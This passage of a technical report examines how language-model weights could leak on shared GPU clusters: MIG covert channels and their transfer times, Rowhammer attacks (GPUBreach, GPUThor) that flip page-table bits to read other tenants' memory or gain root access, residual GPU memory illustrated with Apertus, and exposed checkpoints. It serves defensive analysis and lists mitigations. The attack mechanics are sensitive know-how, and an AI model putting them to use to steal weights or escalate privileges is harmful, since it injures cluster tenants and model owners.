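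| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Page-migration counters | GH200 | 8.5 kilobits per second, 1.5% errors | Which of ten modified GPU programs |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Driver | GH200 | 8.1 kilobits per second, 4% errors | Which of 20 language models, and the total number of tokens |

No attacker in these studies read another partition's memory. Zhang and colleagues did copy out a GPU's memory, but they did this before the attack to study the page tables, using their own tool built on NVIDIA's driver. The attackers timed their own programs, observed whether or when their own pages moved, or recorded PCIe traffic with NVIDIA's monitoring function to identify language models. The results contradict NVIDIA's description of the partitions as fully isolated, but they don't show that MIG's division of the memory itself has failed.

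The accuracy figures also need some care because, in each case, the classifier chose from a short list of programs that the researchers had already recorded. It could not name a model missing from the list, such as a company's private model, and might match it to a public model with a similar structure.

### How long it would take to send a model

To get the weights themselves, an attacker would need a covert channel and a cooperating sender that already has access to them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of malicious code hidden in a machine-learning framework.

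Even with such a sender, a large model would take years to transmit. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 GB. At the 8,500 bits per second of the GH200 counter channel, sending it would take:

140 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits per byte = 1.12 × 10¹² bits

1.12 × 10¹² bits ÷ 8,500 bits per second ≈ 1.3 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 4.2 years

This leaves out errors. If 1.5% of the bits arrive flipped, the useful rate falls to about 7,500 bits per second under the capacity formula, and the transfer takes 4.7 years. The sender and receiver would also have to stay on the same GPU the whole time, or find each other again after every interruption.

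Transmitting a 140 GB model would take about 1.1 years over the TLB channel on the A100, and almost 23 years over the barrier channel on the H100 at its best capacity. A model that size wouldn't fit in a partition of any of these GPUs, and its owner would more likely spread it over several whole GPUs with no other tenants.

Smaller models are more realistic targets. Leaking a 14 GB model with 7 billion weights would take about five months at 8,500 bits per second, or six weeks over the TLB channel. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take a fraction of a second on any of the channels in the table.

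A malicious program inside the victim's job would usually do better to send data over the network than through a covert channel between partitions. An ordinary connection of one gigabit per second could carry all 140 GB in about 19 minutes. The covert channel is therefore useful mainly if the victim's job has no outside connection, or if somebody monitors what it sends.

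## Rowhammer attacks that read other processes' GPU memory

Rowhammer attacks can copy a model's weights directly from a running program's memory, so clearing that memory when the job ends comes too late. Unlike the covert channels between MIG partitions, they need no helper inside the victim's job.

### How a flipped bit opens another process's memory

A GPU's global memory consists of DRAM chips, which store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. The cells form rows, and the chip has to activate a whole row to read anything in it. A Rowhammer attack activates rows rapidly and repeatedly, which drains charge from cells in neighbouring rows. Address translation doesn't block the attack because the attacker accesses only its own rows.

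Memory chips defend against Rowhammer by refreshing every row at regular intervals, which restores the charge. GDDR6, the memory on many graphics and workstation cards, refreshes each row every 32 milliseconds. The chips also track rows that are activated unusually often and refresh the neighbouring rows early. An attacker has to flip bits between refreshes and evade the tracking. An attack that works on one GPU model may fail on another.

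Flipping a bit in a victim's data corrupts the data without revealing it. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto reported the first Rowhammer bit flips on an NVIDIA GPU. They found eight on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory, and used such flips to make AI models less accurate.

An attacker can read another process's data by flipping a bit in a page table. NVIDIA GPUs keep their page tables in global memory, where Rowhammer can flip bits. Each entry contains the number of a physical page, so flipping a bit in that number maps the attacker's virtual address to a different physical page. With 4 KB pages, for example, flipping the bit worth 1,024 shifts the physical address by 1,024 × 4 KB, or 4 MB.

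Access to one wrong page is rarely useful unless that page contains another of the attacker's page tables. In that case, the attacker can rewrite the table's entries as if they were ordinary data, point its own addresses at any part of global memory, and read or change what other processes store there.

### GPUBreach

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a Rowhammer attack that reads other processes' GPU memory on an RTX A6000 with error correction (ECC) turned off. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack became public in April 2026. Two independent teams presented similar attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge. These took over the host computer only if its IOMMU, the hardware that limits a device's access to CPU memory, was off.

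A GPUBreach attacker needs only an ordinary account that can run CUDA programs, but must share a GPU with the victim to steal their data, for example by taking turns in time slices. The attack also depends on unified virtual memory, which gives the CPU and GPU a common set of addresses. It is a widely available feature, but not when several vGPU virtual machines take turns on one GPU. Lin and colleagues list the attack as applicable under NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service and as "unknown" under MIG and confidential computing.

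The assumption that ECC was off was realistic, since the researchers found two cloud providers that rented out workstation cards with it disabled by default. On cards with GDDR6, ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory (3 GB on an A6000) and can slow programs by up to 10%.

The researchers first stole encryption keys from a program that used cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A key stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, and they recovered it in 44 of 1,000 attempts.

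Model weights are an easier target because they stay in place much longer. The researchers attacked a long-running process that served a language model on the same GPU. They used public models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma families, with 7 or 8 billion weights each. Copying about 16 GB of weights took roughly 1.5 minutes, at about 180 MB per second.

They then identified the model's family by comparing simple statistics for each layer, such as the average weight and the share of zeros, with those of known models. This took another 15 minutes. Fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further, scored between 0.97 and 1.00 for similarity to their original model. The margin was sometimes small, as Mistral models also scored 0.94 against Llama 2.

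The researchers left rebuilding a working model from the copied memory to future work. This step is probably not a serious obstacle if the victim's model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, because an attacker can see from the public version how the layers fit together.

GPUBreach can also change memory. The attacker altered one instruction in NVIDIA's library for matrix calculations, which reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models from 57–80% to about 0.1%. The models' running time changed by less than 7%, so a user would have had little reason to suspect the GPU code.

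The attack can also spread from the GPU to the whole node. NVIDIA's driver did not properly check certain messages from the GPU, so an attacker who controlled GPU memory could forge them and gain root access, even with the IOMMU on. A job with a GPU to itself could therefore threaten other users on the same node.

### GPUThor and error correction

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA urged customers to turn on system-level ECC (The Hacker News, 2025). The ECC on these workstation cards can correct one flipped bit in a 16-byte group and detect two. Three flips can look like a single error, in which case the GPU changes a fourth bit that was correct and continues with corrupted data. NVIDIA's advice was good against the attacks known at the time, because they produced so few flips that two or three were unlikely to fall in the same group.

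*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) made such groups of errors much more common. Earlier attacks activated decoy rows, which divert the chip's tracking, as often as the rows that caused the damage. GPUThor concentrates its activations on the damaging rows. The table shows how many bit flips each team reported on an RTX A6000.

| Attack | Flipped bits per GB |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
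| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 |

GPUThor also worked on the RTX A4000, A4500 and A5000. The A5000 had more than three times as many bit flips per GB as the A6000. With ECC off, GPUThor took control of the page tables in about a minute on each of the four cards. With GPUHammer's access pattern, the same attack took seven minutes to 22 hours.

With ECC off, the researchers tested four banks, or sections of memory, on each card. They found 387 groups of 16 bytes with two bit flips and 2 groups with three. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the groups with two flips and both groups with three.

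The researchers could enable ECC only on the A6000, which they owned. The other cards belonged to a cloud provider that didn't let customers change the setting. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gives root access on all four cards with ECC enabled, but the experiments show this only for the A6000.

On that card, with ECC on, the researchers caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but couldn't correct, and one that it failed to recognise as a multiple error. They could cause a detected error about once an hour. Each detected error stopped every program on the GPU and forced a reset. If a reset takes 0.3 hours, as is typical for cloud nodes, the attacker can keep the GPU out of service for almost 23% of the time.

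Both kinds of error could also give the attacker root access to the host. With the unrecognised triple error, the attack continued without a crash and worked with the IOMMU on. After a detected double error, GPU programs kept running for about 10 milliseconds, which was long enough to gain root access if the IOMMU was off. The attacker kept that access after the GPU stopped.

Preparation took four days, but the final stage took less than two minutes. The attacker was the only user of the machine in these tests, which made the layout of GPU memory predictable. Other tenants' programs would probably make it less predictable.

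The triple error gave Lin and colleagues unrestricted access to GPU memory, the same access that GPUBreach used to copy model weights. Stealing another tenant's weights from an ECC-protected A6000 is therefore plausible, but they did not repeat the theft with ECC on, and nobody else has demonstrated it.

### Workstation cards and data-centre GPUs

All the Toronto researchers' successful attacks were on workstation cards with GDDR6. Large data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of chips close to the processor. Some smaller data-centre GPUs, including the A10, L4 and L40, use GDDR6.

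| GPU | Memory | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | GPUBreach, ECC off | Read another process's keys and weights |
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | GPUThor, ECC on | Root access to the host |
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 | GDDR6 | GPUThor, ECC off | Control of GPU page tables |
| A10, L4, L40 | GDDR6 | GPUThor | No flips |
| A30 | HBM2 | GPUThor | No flips |
| A100 | HBM2e | GPUHammer | No flips |

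These negative results are encouraging but limited. GPUThor's tests on the A10, L4, L40 and A30 covered only 1 GB of memory on each. The A100 result comes from GPUHammer's much weaker pattern, which produced two flips per bank on the A6000, compared with more than 14,000 for GPUThor. A stronger attack might therefore flip bits on the A100. Neither study tested an H100.

Newer data-centre GPUs have two further protections. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, Hopper and Blackwell cards with ECC inside the memory chips turn it on automatically. From the A100 onwards, server GPUs can confine an uncorrectable error to the program it affects, so other tenants' programs needn't crash. Lin and colleagues warn that neither would reliably stop triple errors, but this matters only if an attacker can cause them on those GPUs.

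The main clusters at CSCS and NERSC use GPUs with HBM, so the demonstrated attacks don't apply to them. A university department's shared server with RTX A6000 cards is much more exposed.

### NVIDIA's response

The Toronto researchers told NVIDIA about GPUThor on 29 April 2026 and kept it confidential until 25 August at the company's request. In its new security notice, NVIDIA no longer relies on ECC alone. It recommends turning on both ECC and the IOMMU, monitoring memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing how tenants share GPUs. It recommends data-centre products for systems that need stronger assurance. OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for academic research, passed this advice on to its members.

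NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the takeover of the host. This holds for the attack that uses double errors, but the one that uses a triple error took over the host with the IOMMU on because the driver accepted messages from the GPU without adequate checks. Better checks in the driver could prevent that takeover, though they wouldn't stop an attacker from reading GPU memory.

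The notice assigns no CVE number. OSG warns that a driver update alone can't fully solve a hardware problem. In early September, TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) reported that no patch was available. The researchers plan to release their code on 15 November, which will make the attack easier to repeat.

### Defences on a shared cluster

Exclusive node allocation gives the strongest protection against direct theft, because no other tenant's weights are on the node while the attacker's job runs. Giving each job its own GPU on a shared node is weaker, since an attacker with root access to the host could reach other users' jobs.

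Even on an exclusive node, an attacker with root access could leave behind malicious software to spy on the next job, and clearing the GPU's memory wouldn't remove it. An operator could restart the node from a clean system image between users, although this takes longer than an ordinary epilog.

ECC is still worth its overhead on GDDR6 cards. It stopped GPUBreach, and it turned GPUThor's one-minute attack on the A6000 into one that needed days of preparation. The attacker has to prepare on the card it later attacks, because the weak cells differ between cards. That is hard to do on a cluster where the scheduler chooses the node and limits how long each job can run.

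Those days of preparation also give an administrator time to notice the attack. With ECC on, the GPU counts corrected errors and replaces rows that have had uncorrectable errors with spare rows. On the A6000, the researchers used up one bank's spare rows within 18 hours, after which the GPU reported a failure. An epilog could record the error counts after each job and drain the node if they rose sharply. The record would also show whose job was running when they rose.

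Monitoring can still miss an attack. Lin and colleagues found that the count of corrected errors became unreliable after a few thousand, and that the GPU didn't replace rows with unrecognised triple errors. A careful attacker can also prepare without triggering any uncorrectable errors. An alert may also come too late, because an attacker who controls the page tables can copy a 16 GB model in a minute and a half.

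More lasting remedies have to come from NVIDIA and the memory manufacturers. The driver could keep page tables away from users' data, so that an attacker's rows are never next to the tables. The GPU could also attach a cryptographic code to each page table entry and reject entries that have changed. Memory chips that count the activations of every row could prevent the bit flips themselves.

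## What a shared cluster could leak of a model's weights

An attacker who reads residual data can get only what a job left behind when it ended, whereas Rowhammer attacks take weights from a program that is still running. How much of a model the attacker can get from residual data depends on how the job spread the model across its GPUs.

The open language model Apertus is a good example because its developers published the layout as well as the weights. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the supercomputing centre CSCS trained it in 2025 on Alps, the CSCS supercomputer that includes the Clariden cluster. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the training from the centre's side, and *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) gives the model's design.

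### 140 GB of weights

The larger Apertus model has about 70 billion weights at two bytes each, or 140 GB. The published dimensions confirm this. Each of the 80 layers has about 151 million weights for attention, which relates tokens to one another, and 705 million in a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Two tables that convert tokens into numbers and back add about 2.1 billion:

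80 × (0.151 + 0.705) billion + 2.1 billion ≈ 70.6 billion weights ≈ 141 GB

Coles and colleagues put the model's size at about 150 GB, which is too large for the 96 GB of GPU memory in one GH200 module but fits easily in the 384 GB of a four-module node.

### Training leaves an eighth of the model on each node

The training software split the model in two directions. Tensor parallelism divides each weight matrix among several GPUs, which all work on the same layer. The Apertus team fixed this number at four to match the GPUs in a node. Pipeline parallelism gives different groups of layers to different nodes, which pass their results along like stations on an assembly line. The length of the pipeline varied between phases of training. In the phase that taught the model to handle long texts, it was eight nodes, so one copy of the model occupied 4 × 8 = 32 GPUs:

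140 GB ÷ 32 ≈ 4.4 GB per GPU

A node therefore held ten of the 80 layers, or about 17.5 GB of weights. Someone who read all of one node's memory after such a job would get an eighth of the model, which can't produce text without the rest.

The weights would also be a small part of what the reader found. During training, each weight needs a gradient, which shows how to adjust it, and the AdEMAMix method used for Apertus keeps three running averages based on past gradients. Training software usually also keeps a more precise copy of each weight. At four bytes for each of these five numbers, plus two for the weight itself, I estimate that training takes 22 bytes per weight, or 1,540 GB in total. This fits the report by Hernández-Cano and colleagues that their smallest test run used 32 GPUs because of how much memory it needed. Sixteen GPUs would have had only 1,536 GB. Spread over 32 GPUs, the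 estimate is 48 GB each, and the two-byte weights take up about a tenth of that.

The long-text phase used 2,048 GPUs, enough to run 64 copies of the model on different texts. After it ended, the nodes would have formed eight groups of 64, with every node in a group holding the same ten layers. A thief would have needed any one node from each group.

### Inference leaves a complete copy

Running a finished model takes much less memory than training it, because there are no gradients or running averages to store. Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the guide to a later version of both Apertus models, gives a command that serves the 70-billion-weight model on four GPUs. On Alps, those four GPUs would make up one node, which would hold all 140 GB of weights, with 35 GB on each GPU.

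The same command lets the serving program use 80% of each GPU's memory, or about 77 GB on a GH200. The weights leave 42 GB of that free on each GPU, most of which would hold "keys" and "values", numbers that the model computes for each token and stores so that it doesn't have to reprocess earlier text. With the published dimensions, these take up about 0.33 MB per token, so the four GPUs together would have room for roughly 500,000 tokens of users' prompts and the model's answers.

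A thief could probably turn some of these numbers back into text. In the first layer, a token's values depend only on the token itself, and the original Apertus has 131,072 tokens, so anyone with the public weights could calculate the values for every token in advance and look up the stolen ones. This is an inference from the model's design rather than an experimental result, but Pustelnik and colleagues recovered text from GPT-2 with a similar lookup.

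Evaluation jobs, which test a model on standard questions, load it in much the same way. During the Apertus project, most evaluation and inference ran on Bristen, the smaller CSCS cluster with A100 GPUs. A node with four 80 GB A100s would also hold the whole model.

Training doesn't always split a model across nodes. The smaller Apertus model, with 8 billion weights, had only one pipeline stage in its long-text phase, so every node held at least one complete copy.

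| Job | Weights per GPU | What one four-GPU node would hold |
|---|---|---|
| Training the 70-billion-weight model on long texts | 4.4 GB | One eighth of the model |
| Serving the 70-billion-weight model | 35 GB | One complete copy |
| Training the 8-billion-weight model, start of the long-text phase | 8 GB | Two complete copies |
| Serving the 8-billion-weight model on one GPU | 16 GB | A complete copy on that GPU |

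All these results assume that nothing clears global memory when the job ends. NVIDIA's driver should clear it by default, and the next user of the node would then find none of the weights there. The example therefore shows what could leak if the clearing fails or an administrator has turned it off.

### Files cached in GPU memory

Linux keeps copies of recently read files in spare memory so that programs can read them again quickly. On the GH200s in Alps, it can place these copies in the GPU's memory. Coles and colleagues found that a defect in the kernel and driver often prevented Linux from moving them out, so training jobs ran out of GPU memory. The copies could include anything an earlier job had read, such as training texts or a saved model.

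Linux clears a page before giving it to another process, so this is not a leak in itself. But NVIDIA's scrubber acts when a program frees GPU memory, so clearing these pages probably depends on Linux instead. An operator who tests only ordinary GPU allocations could miss them.

CSCS emptied the file caches before each job and ran a script that admitted a node only if a program could allocate at least 90% of its GPU memory. NVIDIA has since fixed the defect in version R570 of its driver. Like Crusoe's check for "residual memory", CSCS's script tested whether memory was available but did not check whether it had been cleared of earlier data.

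### Getting the right nodes

Suppose that the clearing has failed. The thief still has to run a job on the right nodes before other jobs overwrite the data.

According to Prout and colleagues, most schedulers let users see one another's waiting and running jobs by default, so a thief could time the theft by watching for the end of a large training run. On a busy cluster, the nodes it releases may be almost the only free ones, so a short job is likely to start on some of them. Hiding other users' jobs, as MIT Lincoln Laboratory does, makes the end of a run harder to predict.

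The number of nodes matters too. A debug job on Clariden can use up to four. If it received four nodes at random from the 512 that had trained Apertus on long texts, it would find, on average, 3.3 of the eight groups of layers, because some nodes would duplicate others. To collect all eight groups, a thief who drew nodes at random would need on average about

8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 22 nodes

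That is five or six debug jobs. Each user can run only one at a time, and other people's jobs would take over the remaining nodes in the meantime. Schedulers also tend not to choose nodes at random. If the thief were assigned four neighbouring nodes that all held the same layers, they would get the same eighth four times. Someone with permission to run much larger jobs could collect everything at once.

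A thief needs only one node to recover the weights from an inference job, but it must be the node that ran the job, or one of a few if the owner runs several copies. An inference job also releases far fewer nodes than a training run does.

The Apertus team's job scheduling would have made it difficult to steal weights during training. CSCS set up a separate queue for large jobs, with spare nodes in case of failures and a 48-hour time limit. Each job submitted its successor before it ended. Most nodes therefore went from one of the team's jobs to the next, and another user would have had the best chance of stealing weights when a node left the queue or the project finished.

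Alps administrators can also move a node between groups of users by changing its label and reconfiguring it. A node that was training language models can then run climate simulations. CSCS lent the Apertus project extra nodes in this way. Coles and colleagues don't say whether a node restarts or whether its GPU memory is empty at that point. Moving a node expands the set of people who might use it next, so it would be a sensible time to clear its memory thoroughly.

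### Reading the memory and sorting the pieces

The thief isn't necessarily the next user, because many jobs fill only part of a GPU's memory. If the next job put 35 GB into a 96 GB GPU, up to 61 GB of older data could survive. Each later job would probably overwrite more of it, so the chance of finding a complete model falls quickly.

Copying the data is the easy part, because each GPU on Alps has a network connection of 200 gigabits per second, which could carry all 96 GB of its memory in about four seconds at full speed. Writing to the shared file system would take longer but should still fit within a short debug job.

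Putting the data in order is harder. NVIDIA's driver allocates global memory in pages of at least 64 KB. At that size, the 4.4 GB of weights on one GPU would fill about 67,000 pages of 32,768 weights each, mixed with gradients and running averages. The thief's program might receive these pages out of order.

A public design makes this much easier, because the thief knows the size of every matrix. The Apertus training code is public too, so a thief might run it up to the point where it reserves its memory and find each matrix where the victim's job left it. In a 2013 test by Di Pietro and colleagues, an attacker who requested exactly the same amounts of memory as the victim recovered everything. Current drivers may not behave like the one in that test, especially after other jobs have run.

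A model fine-tuned from public weights is even easier to reconstruct. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so the thief can compare a stolen page with the public model to see where it belongs. GPUBreach used a related comparison to identify the families of the models it copied. The thief could also fill any gaps with the public weights, which would probably give a working model that lacked some of the new training.

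For a secret model trained from scratch, the thief has no such guide. Even a thief with the right layers may not know their order, because training software doesn't always give a node consecutive ones. For example, Coles and colleagues mention blocks of five layers in the Apertus pipeline. With eight nodes, the first would normally hold layers 1 to 5 and 41 to 45. The thief can test a finished arrangement by running it, since a badly assembled model produces nonsense. But a failed test gives little indication of which piece is wrong, and the test is useless until the thief has nearly all the pieces.

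Repeated attempts could fill the gaps if the owner keeps training on the same cluster, but the pieces would come from different days, and the weights would change in between. Late in training, pieces from neighbouring days might still work together because the weights may change little, though this is a guess. When Apertus was being trained to handle long texts, for example, the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was only one millionth.

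### What is worth stealing

An attacker would have no reason to extract the weights of the released Apertus models from a shared cluster, because anyone can download them. Swiss AI's download page, *Apertus 70B 2509*, also offers the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The team also published scripts for rebuilding the training data.

Even an open model's weights are secret until their release. The team finished the main training in early August 2025 and released the models in early September. When Swiss AI released version 1.5, the intermediate checkpoints were still to follow "in the coming weeks". Someone who stole weights before their release would gain only earlier access to them.

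A leak may harm other users of a cluster more than the Apertus team, which publishes its weights. If a hospital's researchers fine-tune Apertus on patient records, the weights of their private version might reveal something about the patients. Companies that rent GPUs to train private models also have a commercial interest in keeping the weights secret.

A thief could recover little of a large training set this way, because when a job ends, its GPUs hold little more than the last texts they were processing. Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens but processed at most 16.8 million in one step, about a millionth of the total. A small fine-tuning set is more exposed, because a single step may cover a noticeable part of it.

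On a node that serves a model with public weights, prompts and answers may be the most valuable leftover data. A thief gains nothing by stealing the weights but can use them to read the other data left behind. Any readable fragment of a conversation is also useful to a thief, while a fragment of a model is useful only when combined with most of the rest of the model.

A fragment of a private model might still reveal details of its design, such as the size of its layers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) treats such knowledge as a separate secret that can give a company or country an advantage, and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass some of it on. An eighth of a model could therefore be useful to a competitor even if they could never run it.

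### Checkpoint files and stolen accounts

A thief who can read the owner's files doesn't need GPU memory. Training jobs regularly save their progress so that they can resume after a failure. The Apertus jobs saved a checkpoint every 250 steps to a shared file system. With 4,096 GPUs processing 723 tokens per second each, this works out at

250 × 16.8 million tokens ÷ (4,096 × 723 tokens per second) ≈ 1,400 seconds

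During the fastest phase, a new complete copy of the model reached the disks about every 24 minutes. Unlike leftover GPU memory, a checkpoint contains all the layers from the same moment, can be loaded without any sorting, and stays on disk until somebody deletes it. A thief can copy it days later from another node.

On a shared file system, ordinary permissions protect these files, but a user who makes a directory readable by everyone, perhaps to help a colleague, exposes the model to the whole cluster. MIT Lincoln Laboratory prevents this mistake with a Linux kernel that Prout and colleagues modified so that an ordinary user can't open a file to everybody. Users can share data only through approved project groups, and a "data steward", usually the project's leader, decides who belongs to each group.

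Permissions don't stop an attacker who has stolen a team member's account. The attacker can read everything the owner can, including checkpoints, code and training data.

In May 2020, intruders broke into numerous supercomputing centres in Europe. Centres in Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and possibly Spain went offline for hours or perhaps days to recover, which delayed research on COVID-19. Prout and colleagues call these the most egregious breaches of such systems. They don't explain how the intruders got in or mention any theft of models. The episode is evidence that shared clusters attract capable intruders, but it doesn't show that they used stolen accounts or were after model weights.

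A thief who wants a complete model would do much better with a stolen account or a badly protected checkpoint than with leftover GPU memory. Neither depends on the scheduler assigning the thief a GPU that the model just used, and both work even if the driver clears every byte. Residual data is more attractive to someone who has a legitimate account on the cluster but can't access the owner's files. It could also expose data the owner never saves to disk, such as users' prompts.

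### RAND's framework for protecting weights

The American research organisation RAND published a general framework for this problem in 2024, in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues assess attackers by operational capacity and define five security levels. Irregular, the company of one of the co-authors, counts 38 distinct ways to attack weights in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The attackers range from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states.

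According to SecurityWeek, the measures in RAND's report include developing hardware that keeps weights encrypted and decrypts them only for processing, and the necessary measures could take five years to put in place. If global memory held only encrypted weights, a later job would need the key to read them. The GPU would still have to decrypt each piece before multiplying by it, so readable weights could remain in local memory or registers. Such hardware would reduce the exposure from a complete model to small samples like those in LeftoverLocals, where leaked data of all kinds totaled about 181 MB per query, but operators would still have to clear local memory and registers.

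RAND's highest level, Security Level 5 (SL5), is for systems that could plausibly stop the world's most capable state attackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn it into detailed requirements, starting with those that developers must plan years ahead, such as building data centres and buying hardware. A university cluster can't easily meet such requirements, because it exists to run unknown code from many users. A developer who needs that much protection would presumably have to train on separate machines.

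### Evidence of real thefts

The research on leftover GPU data consists of demonstrations. Trail of Bits and the teams of Di Pietro, Maurice, Zhou and Pustelnik all ran the victim's program themselves, often after planting data they could recognise. The page that reappeared on Evan Andersen's Mac leaked in everyday use, but it was his own data and nobody stole it. None of these cases is evidence that anyone has taken a model from a shared cluster in this way.

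A lack of known thefts wouldn't be strong evidence of safety either, because victims are unlikely to notice the kind of attack Trail of Bits demonstrated. Stealing a checkpoint may at least leave a record of a login or a large file transfer. After a theft from GPU memory, the scheduler's records would show who used the node next, but almost everyone on that list would have just been waiting for a free GPU.
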